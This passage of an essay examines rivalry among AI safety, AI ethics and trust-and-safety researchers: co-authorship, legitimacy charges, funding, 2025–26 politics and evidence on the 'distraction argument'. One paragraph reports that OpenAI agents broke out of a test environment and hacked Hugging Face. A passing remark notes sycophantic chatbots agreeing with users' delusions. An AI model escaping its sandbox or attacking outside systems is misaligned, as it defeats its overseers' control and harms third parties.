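| Unknown training data | Where data came from, copyright and abusive material | What the model memorises and how it generalises |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether the system remains fair | Whether it still works |
| Malicious use | Unethical commands and, more recently, jailbreaking | Attacks on the model and its safeguards |

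The remedies overlapped most in methods for learning what people value and building it into a system. Ethics and safety researchers both need a way to find out what people want, though an ethics researcher may want to know whose values the company consulted, while a safety researcher may want to know whether the system will act on those values under pressure.

To measure change over time, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers has risen over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper rather than the reverse.

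Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have made scientific prose more uniform. That could explain some of the rise, but it explains the one-sided movement less well, because the tools should have affected both fields. Another possible cause is that safety researchers used to write mainly about robots and game-playing agents, and now often write about chatbots with millions of users. An abstract about what a chatbot says to people will resemble an ethics abstract even if its author has never read one.

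### Similar topics, separate authors

The two studies do not contradict each other. Roytburg and Miller pooled six years of papers to measure how separate the authors were, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured a trend. Co-authorship could be low and rising without either study showing it.

There are also good reasons why the two communities might come to study the same subjects sooner than they write papers together. Both now study the products of the same few companies, so they encounter a new kind of chatbot failure at the same time. A researcher can pick up an idea from another field by reading a paper in an afternoon. Writing a paper together can take a year, and the co-authors have to agree on what counts as evidence and where to publish. The safety researcher's funders may give her little credit for a paper at FAccT, while a post on the Alignment Forum may not count towards the ethics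 researcher's tenure. Doctoral students usually write with their supervisors, so the next generation also tends to write within its own community, even when nobody dislikes the other side.

Borrowing without collaboration can cause disputes over credit. If safety researchers study how chatbots treat different groups of users and do not cite the ethics researchers who did so earlier, the topics will converge, but the earlier researchers will have a fair complaint. The specialists in language processing had the same complaint when newcomers rediscovered their methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who distinguish four ways the communities deal with each other, warn that peaceful coexistence without real contact encourages such reinvention. Neither study examined citations, which would show how often reinvention happens. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out funding, although they think it may be one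 of the main causes of open conflict.

Both pairs of researchers counted academic work on online abuse as ethics. Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "content moderation", "hate speech" and "deepfakes", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list "information integrity" among the remedies in ethics. Staff who deal with the abuse appear in the networks only if they publish. An alignment researcher and a fraud investigator at the same company might work together every week without being linked in either network.

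## Legitimacy: whose concerns count as serious

Publications and co-authors matter mostly to other researchers. A minister choosing five people for an advisory panel will probably not read the candidates' papers, and will rely on a general sense of who is entitled to speak on the subject. Legitimacy is the general acceptance that a group has this entitlement.

A group can have legitimacy without being right. The sociologist Mark Suchman pointed out in 1995 that an organisation can break its society's norms and stay legitimate as long as nobody notices. Correct ideas can also lack legitimacy. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. Legitimacy also differs from popularity. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries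 about AI in every demographic group, although heads of government had treated it as serious at the Bletchley summit two years earlier.

A concern may deserve a hearing before anybody knows whether it is correct. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this view as it applies to existential risk, against a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. It argues that the larger the possible harm, the less evidence people should need before they look into it. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, argues that the community deserves a hearing because its members come from many countries and disciplines and have differing financial interests in AI. That makes a shared selfish motive less likely, but it is little evidence that their predictions are accurate.

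Each of the three communities has critics who argue that it does not deserve to be heard. Such criticism is fair if the fault it alleges makes the community's findings or advice worse, but it only serves to exclude a rival if the critic would make the same objection whatever the community found.

### Safety researchers and the charge of a suspect ideology

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors called longtermism a dangerous ideology. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres published a much longer version of the complaint. They named their target TESCREAL, after the initials of seven movements. Transhumanists want to enhance human bodies and minds with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of mind, and singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three are the effective altruists, the longtermists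 and the rationalists, a community Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other movements are closely connected with it.
2. Discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ, are still common in these movements.
3. Billionaires who share the movements' outlook finance the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system meant to do almost any intellectual task. Nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, and its harms fall mostly on marginalised groups.
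4. Warnings that AGI might destroy humanity come from the same outlook as promises of utopia, and they let companies call themselves safety organisations while they build it.

According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers conclude that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. That conclusion goes further than *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's short summary of the paper, which is mainly about the people trying to build AGI. Some safety researchers, including Yudkowsky, want to stop those people.

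The origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation and regression, and ethics researchers now use both to detect discrimination in hiring software.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing, such as that human minds are not special. But the label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks any delay causes deaths. A person can also worry about AI without wanting to settle the galaxy. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believes AI might kill everybody within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

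Brennan overstates this a little, since values matter a great deal when the probability is small. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the foundation took an interest in AI about ten years ago because a low probability of a very big outcome justified the attention. Someone who gives less weight to future generations could accept the same probability and spend the money on malaria.

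The charge of ideology would be fair if the ideology changed the results. One could test this by giving the same experiments to people who accept longtermism and people who reject it, and asking both groups how dangerous the models are. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the argument about eugenics but adds a claim that is easier to check, that the conditions under which companies must act leave out harms to Black people and other marginalised groups. In their published safety frameworks, companies state which test results would make them delay a model or add safeguards. They typically set thresholds for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for AI that speeds up AI research, but not for discrimination. The complaint about this omission does not depend on the argument about eugenics, and it is reasonable even if companies deal with discrimination under other policies.

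### Safety researchers and the charge of serving the companies

Another charge is that safety researchers have a financial conflict of interest. AI companies benefit from safety research because it makes them look responsible. The companies and their shareholders fund some of it, and people are reluctant to contradict their funders. Critics conclude that the public should discount what safety researchers say. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, reported the accusation that people who warn of extinction are distracting from their own business stake in AI.

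The best reply is that many of the people giving the warnings have no such stake. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside the company heads. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not neutral, but the list of signatories is public. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023 largely so that he could criticise the industry freely.

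This reply is more convincing for warnings than for reassurances. A researcher who depends on AI money has a motive to find a company's model safe, so if money is distorting the evaluations, they probably understate the risk.

The problem became more pressing in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The $36m grant came from Coefficient Giving, which is still funded mostly by Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune.

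Much of the future funding may come from AI companies' own shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated in March 2026 that this could amount to $37.8 billion. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that its employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company. TNW adds that a fall in AI share prices would also shrink the budget for checking AI companies.

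Nonprofits have prepared for this to different degrees. Transformer found that METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks what AI systems can do, accepts money from large laboratories. It also found that several others have no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees. Anthropic's policy requires its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but hoping for a donation next year may not count as a financial interest.

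Medical researchers have tested the same suspicion about drug trials, and found that trials paid for by a manufacturer favour its product more often than independent trials do. Researchers could likewise compare what AI evaluators with and without company-linked money report about the same model. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, says that Coefficient refuses to fund the group because the foundation serves Anthropic's interests. Grant records would help to test this related accusation. Without comparisons between evaluators, a nonprofit's funding is a good reason to get a second opinion but not to reject its findings.

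### Ethics as vague advice or as cover

Some of the harshest criticism of AI ethics comes from ethics scholars. They say that much of its advice consists of broad, unenforceable principles, and that companies improve their reputations by adopting them. They conclude that ethics protects companies from scrutiny and changes little else, which critics call ethics washing.

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had issued ethical principles for AI, most of which resembled the traditional principles of medical ethics. But doctors and patients share the aim of improving the patient's health, whereas AI developers and the people their products are used to assess may want opposite things. The principles also leave the hardest choices open. A bank that wants its lending software to be "fair" still has to choose between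 approving the same share of applicants from each group and having the same low error rate for each, because it usually cannot do both.

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, adds that company ethics boards generally lack the power to stop a project, and that professional societies cannot meaningfully punish members who break their codes. He quotes an outside researcher who worked on a stalled effort at Twitter to reduce harassment and thought the company cared more about deflecting criticism than about solving the problem. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) finds little evidence that these documents have changed how anyone designs AI systems.

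Developers complain of vague guidance, but *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) notes that they also complain of weak support and conflicting incentives, which clearer advice would not fix. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) separates the points at which an ethical concern can get lost: developers may never notice it, they may decide that something else matters more, someone may block it, or a team may build a remedy that the company never uses. Vague guidance explains the first of these better than the others. If a manager overruled an ethicist's clear advice, the manager is at fault.

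The best reply to both charges is that companies have adopted several methods from ethics research. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, list bias audits, datasheets and model cards among them. A datasheet records where training data came from, and a model card states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Gebru helped invent both, and Mitchell was lead author of the paper that introduced model cards. The long "system cards" that AI companies now publish with new models grew out of the model card.

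Audits have also changed products. In 2019 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three face classification programs from *Gender Shades*. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17 to 31 percentage points. Programs from two other companies, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified more than a fifth of these women. The three companies might have improved their programs anyway, but the comparison suggests that public criticism helped.

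Requiring audits by law does not guarantee that companies carry them out. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. Some months later, researchers checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18, though they could not tell how many of the others had decided that the law did not apply to them. Chen is concerned instead that a routine of audits and risk reports may leave campaigners unable to question whether a company should collect the data at all.

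The word "ethics" no longer does much to protect companies from criticism. Wilfley and colleagues examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found the word or a variant of it in only 16. The articles from 2024 used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "ethics" seven times. The article that used "ethics" most was about a new compliance officer whose former job title at Uber included the word. These counts don't measure how OpenAI behaves, but a company that wanted to deflect criticism by talking about ethics would presumably use the word more often.

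Critics have begun to speak of "safety washing". *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, compares AI testing with a food scandal in which the Peanut Corporation of America retested contaminated peanuts until it got a negative result. The comparison was speculative at the time, but it suggests the useful check of asking whether a company reports every test it ran or only those its model passed.

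*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) proposes a test for accusations of either ethics washing or safety washing. A principle or an ethics board counts as washing only when the company's regular practice does not match what it has promised. Without such a test, critics can use the accusation to dismiss honest work too. Bietti (2022), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this "ethics bashing", the habit of treating moral philosophy as trivial because companies misuse its language.

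### Integrity work and the charge of censorship

Critics of integrity staff say that they remove or hide lawful posts, that their political opinions influence which ones, and that government officials sometimes tell them what to remove. These critics conclude that integrity staff are censors and that nobody should trust what they say about online harm.

Much trust and safety work has nothing to do with political opinion. At the profession's main conference in July 2025, the sessions dealt with age checks and with apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*. Staff there also talked about building systems to detect adults who groom children. Facebook's published figures show that in every quarter of 2023 it removed hundreds of millions of fake accounts, which scammers and spammers commonly use, and fewer than 20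 million pieces of hate speech. These counts exaggerate the difference in effort, because software catches most fake accounts within minutes, while a person may need to judge a hateful joke.

That defence does not cover the posts the critics have in mind. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about the laptop of Joe Biden's son, and its chief executive later called this a mistake. For several months in 2021 Facebook removed claims that the Covid virus was man-made. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressed the company over Covid posts, and that he regretted not objecting more openly. That same year the Supreme Court considered a case about such pressure but rejected it because the plaintiffs had not shown they were entitled to sue.

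The charge is fair when it concerns a particular decision. Useful evidence would include a rule that staff applied to one party and not the other, a threat from an official, or a high rate of reversals when users with certain opinions appealed. Someone's job title shows none of this, since a person who traces romance scams works in the same department as the person who blocked the laptop story and may never have judged a political post.

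### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

Politicians took up several of these charges after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and the integrity community suffered the most direct consequences. Platformer described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies. Meta rewrote its rules to allow some hateful speech about women, immigrants and transgender people. X stopped using an outside company to detect child sexual abuse material, and NBC later reported hundreds of posts an hour advertising such material. Elon Musk's earlier cuts at X had encouraged other companies to make cuts too, and European regulation had already turned much of the work into paperwork. Many remaining staff said their jobs had barely changed, because new child safety laws kept them busy.

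Hardly anyone in the profession protested in public. Charlotte Willner, who heads its association, told Platformer that the whole point of the industry is that "nobody is supposed to see you." Others kept quiet because they feared for their jobs or safety. Few people outside the companies knew enough about the work to defend it.

In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced a visa ban on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans" (quoted by Raymond for Reuters). PolitiFact names five people whom the State Department sanctioned under the policy: Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four founders of groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation. None was sanctioned for running a platform's moderation team. But the policy also applied to fact-checkers and to trust and safety staff. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026)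 objected that these include people who keep images of child abuse off the internet.

A coalition of researchers sued the State Department over a visa policy in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *State Department Sued Over Visa Policy Tied to Social Media Work*, 2026). On 14 July Judge James Boasberg blocked the policy until the case is over. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by singling out research and advocacy for their viewpoint, according to the coalition's lawyers' summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026). Ars Technica's report on the ruling (2026) notes that the policy authorised investigations and did not require officials to refuse anyone a visa. Raymond quotes Boasberg's objection that the policy affected people "simply because they work in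 content moderation".

Ethics researchers had accused others of holding a suspect ideology, and the government then made the same accusation against them. In July 2025, after the administration had dropped fairness from its AI institute's instructions, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It required agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. The order's best evidence was an image generator that had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. This was a real product fault, and it was fair to criticize whoever caused it, but it does not show that anything is wrong with an audit that counts how often a program mistakes one person for another.

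The US government mainly complained that safety advocates served companies. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He added that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In October David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Ethics researchers had mostly complained that talk of catastrophe helped companies avoid rules, while Sacks complained that it helped one company obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals.

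His version is easy to check against bills. The month before, Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, which places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so it would be a poor way to keep out start-ups. Anthropic may still have had other commercial reasons to support it.

Violence also threatened the safety community's standing. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. As with eugenics, opponents can easily use the connection to make anyone who warns of a catastrophe look dangerous, though it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

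Yet some officials were becoming more interested in catastrophic risks from AI. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy test advanced models for risks that include loss of human control. In February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to talk to Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares. An article in the publication Transformer described it as natural that Sanders was among the first to go, because he has spent his career opposing unaccountable billionaires. Gebru and her co-authors had raised much the same objection to the AI industry in 2023.

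## The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

While Sanders was discussing extinction with Yudkowsky and Soares, he could not also be discussing biased hiring software. Many ethics researchers think this happens on a large scale. Their complaint, which they usually call the distraction argument, has four premises:

1. Attention and money are limited.
2. Existential risk has taken a share of both.
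3. That share would otherwise have gone to the present harms of AI.
4. As a result, governments, companies and researchers deal with present harms less well.

This argument predates ChatGPT. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that books about superintelligence tell wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about but does not make it the greatest risk. In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers suggested in the magazine Noema that because people have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. That October, Buolamwini wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention.

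Talk of extinction could distract legislators from present harms even if it doesn't distract the public. A legislature has limited committee time, just as a newspaper has one front page, a foundation has an annual budget, and a company has only so many researchers. But a member of the public can worry about several things at once.

### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

The best experimental evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi publicly registered their hypotheses before each experiment, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

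Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

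Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up probability and seriousness, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. They asked all three questions in the third study.

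The table gives the estimated effects of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value is the probability of a result at least this large by chance alone, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
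| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates showed a rise instead, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh, from the second study, was a fall of 0.42 points on the ten-point scale that narrowly missed significance. The third study did not reproduce this fall, and its results make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Participants in the third study also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

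These experiments have limits even as evidence about the public. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from months of news coverage. They also rated each risk separately, so they could give every risk a high score without choosing between them. The experiments therefore measured concern, while the distraction argument is mainly about attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

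Swoboda and colleagues examined the distraction argument premise by premise, relying partly on a 2023 review of Google searches, social media followers and grants. Searches for most ethics researchers, their organisations and the harms they study held steady or grew after the warnings about extinction that spring. When interest in existential risk rose, searches about copyright fell somewhat, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, rose by a similar amount. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. But these estimates hold only if no outside event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

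This evidence has little bearing on institutions. A voter may remain just as worried about biased software while her senator spends the month's only hearing on extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Journalists and legislators

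Extinction takes up a small part of the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that reported harms from AI. The articles came from 27 countries and appeared between January 2022 and October 2024. Only 7.2% raised existential risk, while 50.6% dealt with societal risks such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and 32.9% with legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination. The sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, and so probably much of what officials read. The model also put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories, and counting articles treats a front-page story the same as a short item inside.

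*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found that right-leaning American outlets raised existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%. They also covered discrimination or toxic content more often, in 36.1% of articles against 24.9%. If talk of extinction crowded out other subjects, we would expect these outlets to have covered discrimination less. However, some of the right-leaning coverage was about bias against conservatives, which is not what most ethics researchers have in mind.

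The overall share of AI articles with language about danger also rose, from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards, according to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024). Stories about extinction could therefore have displaced stories about new gadgets rather than stories about bias. The same analysis found that articles more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones, which helps neither community much.

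The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of existential risk taking a large share of politicians' attention. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe-related subjects, and the fourth covered harm to democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming rather than the loss of local habitats. They also point to domestic law, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes. Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud as well as weapons.

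These examples show that politicians kept acting on present harms, but not that they did as much as they would have without the extinction warnings. Swoboda and colleagues' evidence also ends in 2024. Since then, state legislatures have considered the roughly 100 chatbot bills of 2026, mostly about harm that has already happened. By contrast, the British government dropped bias from its AI institute's work in 2025 but kept loss of control. That change looks like crowding out, although ministers justified it by citing crime and national security, not extinction.

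### Funders and company research teams

Existential risk has clearly drawn money from funders, but it is much harder to show that ethics researchers would otherwise have received that money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Most of this money came from donors close to effective altruism, whose other main causes include malaria and the welfare of farm animals. If these donors had never heard of superintelligence, they might well have given more to those causes instead.

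The foundations that support ethics research did not withdraw after the warnings of 2023. The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.33 million for three years, an increase from about $110,000 to more than $400,000 a year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute also rose, from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have been under way before the warnings. The $500 million that ten foundations promised in 2025, partly for other subjects, is better evidence that funding continued afterward. But nobody knows how much these foundations would have given without the news coverage of extinction.

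The best evidence for the distraction argument is the research that AI companies publish. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues conclude that only universities now give attention to research on ethics and bias in these models. They divided credit for each paper among its co-authors' employers and counted 53 papers on misinformation from universities and eight from companies.

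Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and an "x-risk" ideology, but they tested neither explanation. Commercial incentives alone could explain most of the pattern. Alignment research makes a chatbot more useful to customers, while a paper showing that the chatbot treats Black patients worse could become evidence in a lawsuit. Only about 16% of the companies' papers dealt with safety or reliability at all, so bias research competed for staff with areas much larger than work on extinction.

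The method also makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. A language model assigned each paper to a single category from its title and abstract, and it put some well-known papers on sycophancy under alignment, although sycophancy already harms people whose chatbots agree with their delusions. Companies may also study bias without publishing the results. Internal records of who changed teams, and why, would be much better evidence than published papers.

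### Whether concerns about AI reinforce one another

Swoboda and colleagues think attention to existential risk may increase attention to other risks, because people who ask how AI could cause a catastrophe have to consider many smaller failures along the way. Rules made for one purpose can also serve another. An independent audit can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities, and a whistleblower law can protect people whichever kind of risk they report.

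In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and a prominent critic of AI hype, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared. He did not think the argument had proved right about policy either, because since Biden's order the two communities had often benefited from each other's efforts even though they were reluctant to work together.

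There is less evidence that attention to extinction risk helps address present harms than that it doesn't distract from them. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, but the effect was smaller in the third study. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that removing biased and toxic text from training data could reduce present harms while doing little about existential risk. A company with only one team to spare would have to choose between that work and work on existential risk.

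### The opposite complaint

Some safety researchers think present harms distract from the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems, which obviously would not kill everyone, derailed the effort to prevent extinction. Others say that safety's association with ethics turned the Trump administration against the word "safety" and made officials less willing to listen to warnings about catastrophe. The word did disappear from the American institute's name, but work on AI control and weapons survived while work on fairness did not, so the association seems to have harmed ethics researchers more.

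Hoes and Gilardi's data could also help test this complaint, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. But their article gives regression estimates only for the extinction headlines.

Some people who are worried about extinction raise a different objection. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction fail to move the public to act. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least persuasive in each. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Existential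 risk ranked only fourth even among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group that found it most persuasive.

This test made people choose between messages, whereas Hoes and Gilardi asked for ratings. But it measured only which messages people preferred, not whether they later signed a petition or wrote to a politician. Its three messages about extinction are also a small sample of what could be said. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one odd message about an AI therapist.

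Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI.

Messages about extinction can change beliefs, at least among people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that after a public talk and discussion at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. That audience was already far more worried than most people, and a higher estimate does not necessarily lead to political action. Surveys of the general public give conflicting results. Trippenbach and colleagues report that concern about losing control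 of AI has held steady at around 60%, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, cites Seismic data showing that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Outrage over a chatbot's role in a suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory testing before release, though they admit it might produce only an age limit. Their search data give the plan some support. In August 2025, news about the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine set off a surge of searches for "AI suicide". Searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" rose at the same time, so a present harm seems to have drawn attention to extinction.

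If extinction messages get so little public attention, they can hardly have drawn much of it away from present harms. Any serious distraction is more likely among the officials, donors and companies that safety advocates spent a decade trying to persuade.

### Which premises hold up

The second premise has the best support, since existential risk clearly took a share of philanthropic money and most of the risk agenda at Bletchley. The first is true of a grant budget or a summit timetable, but public concern and news coverage of AI's dangers can grow. The third premise is the weakest because nobody has shown that the donors would otherwise have funded ethics research or that companies would have studied bias. The fourth premise depends on the third.

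## Rival expert communities in earlier fields

Nobody can observe what donors and companies would have done since 2023 without the warnings about extinction. But experts on other dangers have had similar disputes, and some of these are old enough that historians can say how they turned out. Gieryn's cases were mostly about standing and money, while in accident research, climate policy, AIDS treatment and bioethics, rivalry also affected which dangers people noticed.

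### Accident research and the limits of good management

On 28 March 1979 a pump stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water. They cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted.

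The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling together make such accidents almost inevitable, whatever precautions managers take (*Normal Accidents*, 1984, updated 1999). In a complex technology, parts interact in ways no single operator can foresee or follow. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safeguards can make matters worse by adding complexity. The publisher's summary of the book gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Perrow wanted societies to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

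From the mid-1980s, a group at Berkeley that included the political scientist Todd La Porte studied organisations where serious accidents were rare although the work was dangerous, which they called "high-reliability organisations". They watched people at work on navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at an electricity company with a nuclear plant. They found plenty of backup, constant training and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge when things got busy. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop a landing.

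The two sides sometimes caricatured each other. The title of Clarke's 1993 paper, *Drs. Pangloss and Strangelove Meet Organizational Theory*, alludes to Voltaire's philosopher who thinks everything is for the best and to Stanley Kubrick's mad nuclear strategist. La Porte titled one reply "A Strawman Speaks Up", and objected that his group had described how some organisations avoid accidents but had never claimed that good management could always prevent them. The political scientist Scott Sagan was fairer than most. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), that the Berkeley researchers had no "naive belief" in perfectly rational people, but held the more plausible view that a well-designed organisation can make up for its members' weaknesses.

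Sagan also tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, which looked like an easy case for the optimists because the crews were highly disciplined, money was plentiful, and there had been no accidental war or nuclear explosion. He reasoned that if Perrow was right, the files should still contain many close calls.

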